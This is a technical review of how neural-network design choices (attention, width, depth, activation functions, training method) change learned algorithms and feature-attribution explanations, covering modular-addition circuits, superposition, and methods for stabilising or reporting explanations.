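Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks. Gradient symmetry is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings. It is high for the Pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the embeddings, and lower for the Clock, which multiplies them. Distance irrelevance is low if the correct answer's logit depends mainly on the difference a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. A network with constant attention, which can only add the embeddings, had a gradient symmetry of 99% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 33% and 0.85 for a network with ordinary attention.

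They then varied the strength of attention, α, by replacing the attention weights M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where every entry of J is 1.

- **Attention.** Networks with weak attention learned the Pizza algorithm and those with strong attention learned the Clock, with a sharp transition between them.
- **Width.** In one-layer networks with a width of 32 to 512, the transition came at a higher α in wider networks. Widening a network while keeping α fixed can therefore change its algorithm from Clock to Pizza. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less.
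- **Depth.** The embeddings formed circles in 34% of one-layer networks, but in only 10%, 12% and 6% of networks with two, three and four layers. The others formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind them for future work.

The results for attention and width come only from networks with circular embeddings, so they describe about a third of the one-layer networks.

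Attributing the answer to the inputs would miss all of these differences, because networks that are right on all 3,481 possible pairs compute the same function from inputs to answers. Suppose we use Shapley values to explain whether the network outputs the correct answer, coded as 1 or 0, and replace absent inputs with random numbers. With one input or neither known, the output matches the correct answer 1 time in 59. With both known, it always matches. Each input therefore gets ½(1 − 1/59), or about 0.49, for every pair and every network. In the earlier sections' comparisons of attributions, equally accurate networks usually computed different functions, whereas here a design choice can change the mechanism without changing any answer.

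The two algorithms produce different logits, so attributing a logit can show that something has changed. Gradient symmetry, for example, compares two gradient attributions. But finding out what the network does instead requires analyzing its internal computation.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, which approximates the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, we can identify a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers with no common factor. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

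In their account, each unit's response to the inputs is a wave whose frequency corresponds to one of the circles. The unit supports a group of answers that are close together on that circle. Units with other frequencies support other groups, and only the correct answer belongs to all of them. For example, Zhong and colleagues found the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 in a Pizza network. If we use these in the simpler Clock formula, frequency 17 alone gives the correct answer a logit of 1 and an answer that is wrong by 7 a logit of 0.994. When we add the logits from all three frequencies, the correct answer gets 3 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1.94.

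McCracken and colleagues tested this account on networks with one to four layers. In a wide range of training settings, the networks stayed perfectly accurate when the researchers replaced the units' activity with fitted waves. The number of frequencies also grew with the logarithm of p, as their theory predicts.

This part of the dispute is about the level of description. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can differ greatly in detail, but they compare the circuits to two programs that use the same search method and store their data differently. A shared abstract algorithm is therefore compatible with the original finding that attention changes how a network combines its inputs.

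In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) from the same group claim that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. They examined the values entering the first layer of ReLU units in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For units with the same frequency, these values formed a flat disc in both networks, as the Pizza algorithm predicts.

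They also trained 703 networks of each design. The table compares the designs using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero if they are identical. The last column covers networks without attention, which either add the two embeddings or concatenate them (place them side by side).

| Property | Constant and ordinary attention | Added and concatenated inputs |
|---|---|---|
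| How far from a = b the units respond most strongly | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.25 |
| Gradient symmetry | 0.77 | 1.38 |

Changing the attention barely affected the first two properties but clearly changed gradient symmetry, which contradicts the paper's statement that the two attention designs are very close under all metrics. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the Clock can't occur if each first-layer unit receives one wave in a plus one wave in b. But that assumption excludes the multiplication that defines the Clock, so the proof is only as strong as the evidence for the assumption. Their appendix reports that a few units in networks with ordinary attention also have a component that depends on a + b. These networks seem to compute mostly like a Pizza network, with a small amount of multiplication.

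Their results also weaken the case for using the two measures to identify the Clock. Networks with concatenated inputs have low gradient symmetry and high distance irrelevance, like the Clock, even though they have no attention layer to do the multiplication. These networks keep a and b separate, so the values form a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc. How a network combines its inputs can therefore change its internal geometry more than attention does.

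A formula's fit to the logits doesn't settle which algorithm a network uses either. In one Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance of the logits from a single circle, but the Clock formula explained 75%. The Clock formula would explain about 80% even if a network followed the Pizza formula exactly.

### Later work on modular addition

Design choices can also change how many frequencies a network uses. One-layer networks with one-hot inputs use every available frequency, which is 29 for p = 59. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces this to a few, but they don't know why.

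*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how each unit in a network gets its frequency. The network had one-hot inputs and one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, and was trained on addition modulo 23. Each unit ended up with a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 possible frequencies. Individual units gave noisy signals, but the noise cancelled when the network added them up. The paper's theory is that the frequencies compete within each unit, and the starting weights determine which one wins. An explanation such as "unit 12 has frequency 3" may therefore hold for only one training run, even if the network uses the same algorithm in others.

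*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) kept the architecture the same and varied the training method. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units and concatenated one-hot inputs, with p = 31. Every training method that led to accurate answers on new pairs produced the same wave-based algorithm. It was not the Pizza algorithm, which fits the evidence that concatenated inputs don't produce a disc.

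The number of units involved varied, however. If aⱼ is the size of unit j's outgoing weights, the effective number of units is

(Σⱼ aⱼ)² / Σⱼ aⱼ².

The effective number of units was about 154 with the common optimiser Adam, and 254 when Sager and colleagues gave every unit in the first hidden layer an equally strong learning signal. Test accuracy was 99.8% with Adam and 97.6% with equal signals. In a layer of 2,048 units, the effective number was 332 with Adam and 2,046 with equal signals. Widening a network trained with Adam may therefore add mostly unused units, and a ranking of units by importance depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

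Sometimes an apparent difference between algorithms comes from the variables used to describe them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines modular multiplication. Earlier work had found a dense mix of all frequencies there, but only a few frequencies in addition. If p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of some fixed number modulo p, so multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For p = 7, the powers of 3 include 3² = 2, 3³ = 6 and 3⁵ = 5, so 2 × 6 = 5 becomes 2 + 3 = 5 in the exponents. The paper concludes that the dense mix results from the usual numbering, not from a different algorithm.

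It is uncertain how far these results apply to large models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model, used the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months and days of the week, instead of separate mechanisms for the 12-month and 7-day cycles. This result covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether a different architecture would learn the same mechanism.

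### When one unit responds to several features

In networks trained on modular addition, a unit often has one clear role, but in other networks a single unit can respond to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a red colour or a dog's snout. Width is one reason, because a layer with more features to represent than units can't give each feature its own unit, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out.

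In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can store the extra features. They trained a small model to compress five features into two units and then recover them, with a ReLU at the output. When the features were usually present, the model kept only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. They call storing more features than units superposition.

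The drawback is that features interfere with each other. The table shows the value recovered before the ReLU for each of five features arranged in a regular pentagon, when the features present have a value of 1.

| Features present | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

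If only feature 1 is present, a ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes all the false values. A linear model can't remove them, so it does best by storing only the two most important features, much as PCA would. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the highest value belongs to feature 2, which is absent, and the ReLU doesn't help. Superposition therefore works well only when features rarely occur together.

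An explanation of a single unit is then hard to interpret. If feature 1 points along the first unit's axis, the table's first row also gives that unit's responses to the five features. Removing the unit would affect all five features.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was unclear how far their results applied to real networks. Later work suggests that a wider layer makes it possible for each unit to have one meaning, but doesn't guarantee it. In the experiments of McCracken and colleagues, units in narrow networks often had a weaker second frequency, which became less common as the networks got wider. But *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites a study by Lecomte and colleagues in which units responded to several features even though there was enough room to separate them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes this to noise in the units and penalties that encourage sparse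 activity.

How wide a layer must be also depends on how we recover the features. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), if a single linear map has to recover every combination of active features, the required width grows almost with the square of the number of active features. With methods that search for a sparse solution, the width can grow in proportion to that number. A simple linear method might therefore miss a feature that the layer contains.

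### Why activation functions make single units special

The two units in the pentagon example have no activation function, so we could rotate the pentagon by any angle and adjust the output weights to match without changing the function the model computes. Implementation-invariant attributions of the inputs would therefore stay the same. But the rotation would change what each unit responds to, so the units' individual responses have no special meaning.

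An activation function that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom. For example, rotating the values (1, −1) by 45° gives (1.41, 0), which a ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). The order matters because ReLU treats the directions of individual units differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues call these unit directions a privileged basis. Such a basis makes features more likely to line up with single units, although superposition can still prevent this.

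Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested this by comparing autoencoders that differed only in their activation function. One version applied tanh to each unit. The other used an isotropic function, which treats all directions alike:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖.

The isotropic version of tanh changes the length of the whole list of values but keeps its direction. For the values (3, 4), ordinary tanh gives (0.995, 0.999), which is almost the corner (1, 1). The isotropic version gives (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction as the input.

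With ordinary tanh, the internal values tended to form separate clusters arranged according to the directions of the units, while with the isotropic version they remained more continuous. An earlier study, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), used activation functions whose special directions could be rotated, and Bird reports that the clusters moved with those directions. Some of the neat categories that researchers find in single units may therefore come from the activation function rather than the data.

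Bird removed other sources of special directions from the autoencoders, including one-hot class labels. Ordinary classifiers still have them, so changing only the activation function might have less effect there. In preliminary results, stronger clustering also coincided with larger reconstruction errors, which suggests that making units easier to interpret could reduce performance.

*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) applies isotropic activation functions to networks that gain or lose units. In an isotropic layer, what a single unit responds to depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, so explaining units one at a time makes little sense. A researcher would have to explain directions or groups of units instead.

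## Can explanations be made less dependent on design choices, and should they be?

Researchers have proposed choosing a network with its explanations in mind, combining several networks, and training a network to react less to small changes in its input. These methods address different kinds of variation, and each has a drawback.

### Tuning for agreement between methods

Developers usually choose settings such as width and learning rate by searching for the lowest prediction error. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein (2025), in *Tuning for Trustworthiness*, added a second goal to the search, which is that DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP should agree about the network. They average each method's scores for each input over the dataset, and offer three measures of agreement between the resulting lists:

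- the largest difference between any two methods' scores for an input, added up over the inputs
- the variance of the methods' scores for an input, added up over the inputs
- the average Spearman correlation between pairs of methods.

They tried the third measure on California house prices, a dataset with eight inputs. All the networks had four hidden layers, with 4 to 1,024 units in the first. They also varied the activation function, the optimiser, dropout and the length of training.

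They ran the search with three different goals. The first was to minimise error alone, and the second gave error and agreement equal weight. The third converted error and agreement to desirabilities between 0 and 1 and took their geometric mean. An error of 0.7 or a correlation of 0.5 has a desirability of 0, while an error of 0.1 or a correlation of 1 has a desirability of 1. The network from the error-only search has an error desirability of 0.72 but an agreement desirability of 0.05, so it would score √(0.72 × 0.05), or 0.19. The network from the desirability search has the same error desirability and an agreement desirability of 0.97, so it scores √(0.72 × 0.97), or 0.84.

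The validation data guided the search, and the test data played no part in it.

| Goal of the search | Units in first layer | Agreement, validation | Agreement, test | Error, validation | Error, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error only | 256 | 0.524 | 0.826 | 0.269 | 0.266 |
| Equal weights | 1,024 | 0.984 | 1.0 | 0.286 | 0.359 |
| Desirability | 32 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.267 | 0.346 |

The search found networks on which the methods agree. With eight inputs and three methods, an agreement value of 0.984 means that one method swaps two neighbouring ranks and all the other ranks match. In the error-only network, by contrast, latitude had a strongly positive average score under integrated gradients and KernelSHAP but a strongly negative one under DeepLIFT.

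This improvement came with a 30 to 35% higher test error. Some of that increase could be chance, since the table compares only one chosen network per goal. The agreement measure also varies with the data used. The same network, chosen for low error alone, scored 0.524 on one set of houses and 0.826 on another.

The higher error may also have a systematic cause. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree when each input acts separately, so selecting networks for this agreement may favour those with weak interactions between inputs. If location affects prices through latitude and longitude together, such a network would predict prices less accurately. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein didn't measure interactions, so this is a guess.

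Methods can also agree and all be misleading. For f = x₁ + 20x₂(1 − x₂) at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (1, 0), and so does DeepLIFT if the network computes the two terms separately. Yet lowering x₂ to ½ would raise the output from 1 to 6. All three methods miss this because the second term is 0 at both the input and their shared baseline. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein acknowledge that their measures don't assess whether explanations are correct. They still assume that agreement suggests the network has learned meaningful patterns instead of spurious ones, but a linear model that relied entirely on a spurious input would get identical scores from every method.

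Optimizing for explanations also risks making them misleading. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier work in which researchers trained a model to discriminate on real data while appearing fair under LIME and KernelSHAP. A search that rewards attractive explanations could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

Agreement between methods is also different from agreement between designs. The two searches that rewarded agreement between methods chose networks with 1,024 and 32 units in the first layer, but the study doesn't compare those two networks' explanations.

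### Averaging and its limits

Another option is to train several networks and average their attributions. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, which are linear in the model, the average equals the attribution of the networks' average prediction. Averaging ten networks trained from different seeds cuts the standard deviation due to the seed to about a third. Such averaging doesn't remove differences between architectures, which persisted after it in the image-authenticity study.

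Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, show that an average can also suggest distinctions that the data don't support. They generated 1,000 cases from a formula that simplifies to

y = −4 cos 2x₁ − 4 cos 2x₂ + 1.5x₃ + noise,

with a fourth input that has no effect. They trained five ReLU networks with hidden layers of 50, 20 and 10 units, and explained the prediction at the point where every input is π/2. The networks' typical test errors were 0.47 to 0.62, against a standard deviation of 4.91 in y. Because the formula is additive, we can calculate the true Shapley values for comparison.

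| Input | True Shapley value | SHAP value of the average network |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4.54 | 3.90 |
| x₂ | 4.54 | 4.65 |
| x₃ | 2.36 | 2.23 |
| x₄ | 0 | −0.15 |

The average of the five networks had an error of 0.42, lower than that of any single network, but it ranked x₂ above x₁ although the two have equal effects. Four of the networks gave the same ranking. The fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked x₁ first, but the average does not show this difference.

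### Reporting only what all good models agree on

Laberge and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which one input is said to matter more than another only if every good model ranks them that way. In the example, all five networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, so both can be said to matter more than x₃. The rule does not rank x₁ against x₂, and it leaves out x₄ because its sign differed between networks.

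The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unordered. Suppose three equally accurate models rank the features A, B and C as follows.

| Statement | Model 1: A, B, C | Model 2: A, C, B | Model 3: B, A, C | All agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | yes | yes | no | no |
| A above C | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B above C | yes | no | yes | no |

The rule of Laberge and colleagues keeps only "A above C", the one statement that holds in all three models. The average ranks are 1.33, 2 and 2.67, which would give the complete order A, B, C and hide that "A above B" and "B above C" each fail in one of the three models. Laberge and colleagues prove that their rule never contradicts the averages, as long as every averaged model is within the error tolerance. It only leaves out the less certain statements.

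For linear regression, we can check every good model without training any of them. Let w* be the best weights, A the covariance matrix of the inputs, and t the extra squared error we will tolerate. Across all models within the tolerance, a weighted sum aᵀw of the weights ranges over

aᵀw* ± √(t · aᵀA⁻¹a).

Suppose the best model is x₁ + 0.5x₂, both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and t is 0.01. At the point (1, 1), the score of x₁ exceeds that of x₂ by 0.5 in the best model. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the difference lies between 0.36 and 0.64 in every good model, so they all rank x₁ first. If the correlation is 0.99, the difference can be anything from −0.91 to 1.91, so good models can disagree about which input ranks first. The sum of the two scores still lies between 1.40 and 1.60. An analyst could therefore report the joint contribution of two correlated inputs with confidence,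 even when the data don't determine how much each one contributes.

Laberge and colleagues applied an extended version of this calculation to the prices of 1,446 houses, using additive models with curved effects and tolerating an extra error of $200. For one of the most expensive houses, every good model ranked overall quality first. Three other features mattered in every good model, but their order varied. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage clearly lowered the predicted price in the best model, but the sign of this effect varied among the good models, so the explanation omitted it.

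The consensus still depends on preprocessing. Before fitting the models, Laberge and colleagues kept only one input from each highly correlated pair, because they expected such pairs to cause disagreement. The models' agreement therefore doesn't show whether a dropped input matters more than the one kept from the same pair.

The drawback is that fewer statements remain as the tolerance rises. The exact method also works only for additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests. For neural networks, a user has to train a sample and check whether the explanations match, and a small sample can easily miss the networks whose explanations differ. If 10% of good networks reverse a ranking, a sample of five will include none of them 59% of the time, and a sample of thirty will include none 4% of the time.

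Combining explanation methods on a single network takes less training. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) merge the rankings from DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP, and penalise inputs whose scores differ in sign between methods. They point out that a simple average can hide an important input, since scores of v, v and −2v average to zero. But the merged ranking no longer measures a defined quantity, such as a change from a baseline. It also describes only one network, so it can't show what another design would have learned.

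Their procedure also tests whether the merged ranking holds for similar cases. It creates at least 100 slightly altered copies of a case by moving it towards nearby examples, keeps those with the same predicted class, and averages the correlations between their rankings and the original's. A case counts as robust only if this average and the average predicted from neighbouring cases both exceed a threshold, typically 0.8. Most of the computing time goes into running three methods on every copy.

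### Training for robustness

The third remedy changes the network itself. Bansal and colleagues compared ordinary GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 classifiers with robust versions produced by adversarial training. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly.

Adding random noise to the photographs changed the gradient maps of the robust networks much less than those of the ordinary networks. The average rank correlation between the maps before and after adding noise was about 36 times as high for the robust networks. The ratio is so large because the ordinary networks' maps before and after were almost uncorrelated. Their average correlation was at most about 0.03, since a correlation can't exceed 1.

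Some methods were also less sensitive to their own settings when applied to robust networks. SmoothGrad maps were almost identical regardless of the number of noisy copies. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest blurred area that removes the prediction. Compared with ordinary networks, its maps were 1.4 times as similar when the number of search steps changed and 1.22 times as similar when the random seed changed. Bansal and colleagues found no consistent improvement for LIME or for masking with a sliding patch. They suggest this is because robust training protects against changes to individual pixels, whereas these two methods remove whole regions.

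Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.9% to 50.9% for GoogLeNet and from 75.6% to 56.3% for ResNet-50. The new networks therefore compute quite different functions from the more accurate originals, and their steadier maps don't explain those originals.

More recently, Bhusal and colleagues found the mixed effects on stability described earlier, and they also show an example in which adversarial training made the map sparser but left out relevant parts of the image. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that adversarial training often makes image features easier for people to interpret but can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data.

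These experiments measure how stable explanations are under input noise or changed method settings. They don't show that robust networks with different architectures, or from different training runs, would have more similar explanations. Lower curvature gives some reason to expect this, as it does with smooth activation functions.

### Stability without information

A method that returned the same map for every image and every network would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing. Stability measures alone can't detect this problem. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, for example, searches for the small change to an image that alters its map most while keeping the prediction the same. The paper's method scores about 90 times better than the next best on average, but a constant map would score even better.

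Smoothing can make the explanations of different networks look more alike. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradient maps of the robust one. The more noisy copies they averaged, the more similar the maps became, up to 1.4 times the original similarity. Guided backpropagation also raised the average similarity, from 0.24 to 0.38. The networks hadn't changed, so a reader could mistake an effect of the method for similarity between the networks.

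Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, separate a method's stability from its sensitivity to the target, meaning whether it gives different maps for different outputs. They take one image and one network, explain every output, divide each map by its sum, and use the resulting maps as the columns of a matrix R. Each singular value of R (σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …) measures the strength of one independent pattern in the maps.

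Stability is 1/σ₁, because a small σ₁ keeps the map from growing much whichever combination of outputs the user explains. This differs from stability across seeds or architectures. Sensitivity is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), and the combined score is sensitivity times stability. The table gives three possible sets of maps for a network with two inputs and the outputs "cat" and "dog".

| Maps | Scores for cat | Scores for dog | σ₁ | Sensitivity | Combined score |
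|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy | (3, −2) | (−2, 3) | 5 | 5.10 | 1.02 |
| Clear | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The constant maps are as stable as the clear ones, and the noisy maps are the most sensitive. Only the combined score ranks the clear maps as the best, but it doesn't measure whether they are right. If a method swapped the two clear maps, so that each animal's evidence counted for the other, the singular values and the score would stay the same.

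Maess and colleagues tested this on VGG16 with ImageNet photographs and on an 11-layer network with MNIST digits. They varied the setting γ of an LRP rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions. The maps were noisy but specific to the class at γ = 0.005, while at γ = 0.3 they were smooth but hardly distinguished between classes. An intermediate value of 0.04 gave the best combined score on both datasets.

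The right setting may depend on the architecture. Maess and colleagues derive a limit on how much each layer can amplify the relevance it receives,

1 + 2c/(1 − c + γ),

where c is the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions among the layer's active units. For c = 0.9, the limit is 19 at γ = 0 and 5.5 at γ = 0.3. The limits of successive layers multiply, so the same γ can leave a deep network with much noisier maps than a shallow one. Using one value for both keeps the method constant, but could give the two networks maps of different quality.

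The best setting depends on the measure. On ImageNet, the maps did best at γ = 0.3 both in a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels and in a measure of how concentrated the scores are, but Maess and colleagues find that the maps are too insensitive to the class at that value. They advise caution about drawing general conclusions from any single measure.

### When variation should stay

Whether to remove variation depends on its cause and on the reader's question.

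| Why the explanations differ | Question about one deployed model | Question about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the method | Remove it with more samples | Remove it with more samples |
| Different implementation of the same function | Remove it with an invariant method | Remove it with an invariant method |
| Different variables | Translate into common variables | Translate into common variables |
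| Different function | Keep it | Report the consensus and the spread |

The two questions conflict in the last row. Consensus is useful to a biologist looking for proteins that respond to infection, but it can't rule out a mistake that all the models share, such as relying on a flaw in how the laboratory processed the samples.

When a bank rejects a loan application, averaging explanations over models the bank didn't use would give the applicant a more stable explanation, but not one of the bank's actual decision. If the bank deploys the whole ensemble, the averaged explanation is the right one. Robust training and tuning can also be legitimate, because they change the deployed model along with its explanation.

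Laberge and colleagues fitted kernel ridge regressions, a smooth type of model, to scores from COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to rate defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. They compared a 22-year-old Black defendant who had no prior offences and a score of 6 to a 54-year-old white defendant who had three prior offences and a score of 3. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the gap. In some of the models whose loss was within 2% of the minimum, race's contribution had the opposite sign, but age had the largest effect in all of them.

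The data therefore don't determine whether race explains the gap. COMPAS is one particular model, and it may use race, directly or through related inputs, even if equally good models don't. Laberge and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about COMPAS from their study, because their models had 7 inputs and the real system uses 137. An auditor would need access to COMPAS itself to find out whether it uses race.

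### What to report

Readers can judge how much an explanation depends on design choices only if its author reports those choices. The following example uses invented results for a network that predicts house prices.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Architecture and training | Three layers of 64 ReLU units, trained for 100 epochs with Adam |
| Preprocessing | Numerical inputs as z-scores, region one-hot encoded, no dimension reduction |
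| Output explained | Price in dollars, not its logarithm |
| Method and baseline | Integrated gradients from the training mean, 200 steps |
| Variables explained | Original inputs, with the region columns left out |
| Seeds and accuracy | 30 seeds, with test R² between 0.78 and 0.80 |
| Spread of the explanations | For this house, floor area ranks first in all 30 runs and age ranks between second and sixth |

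The author should report the spread for individual cases as well as averages, because a stable average ranking can hide large changes for one house. Any comparison of architectures should use a separate set of seeds for each architecture and networks of similar accuracy.

The number of seeds limits how strong a claim of agreement can be. If n independent runs all give the same ranking, then with 95% confidence, at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of all runs would reverse it. This bound is 45% for five runs, 26% for ten and about 10% for thirty. Five runs that agree are therefore weak evidence that a ranking would hold after retraining, and they don't test whether it would hold with a different architecture or different preprocessing.
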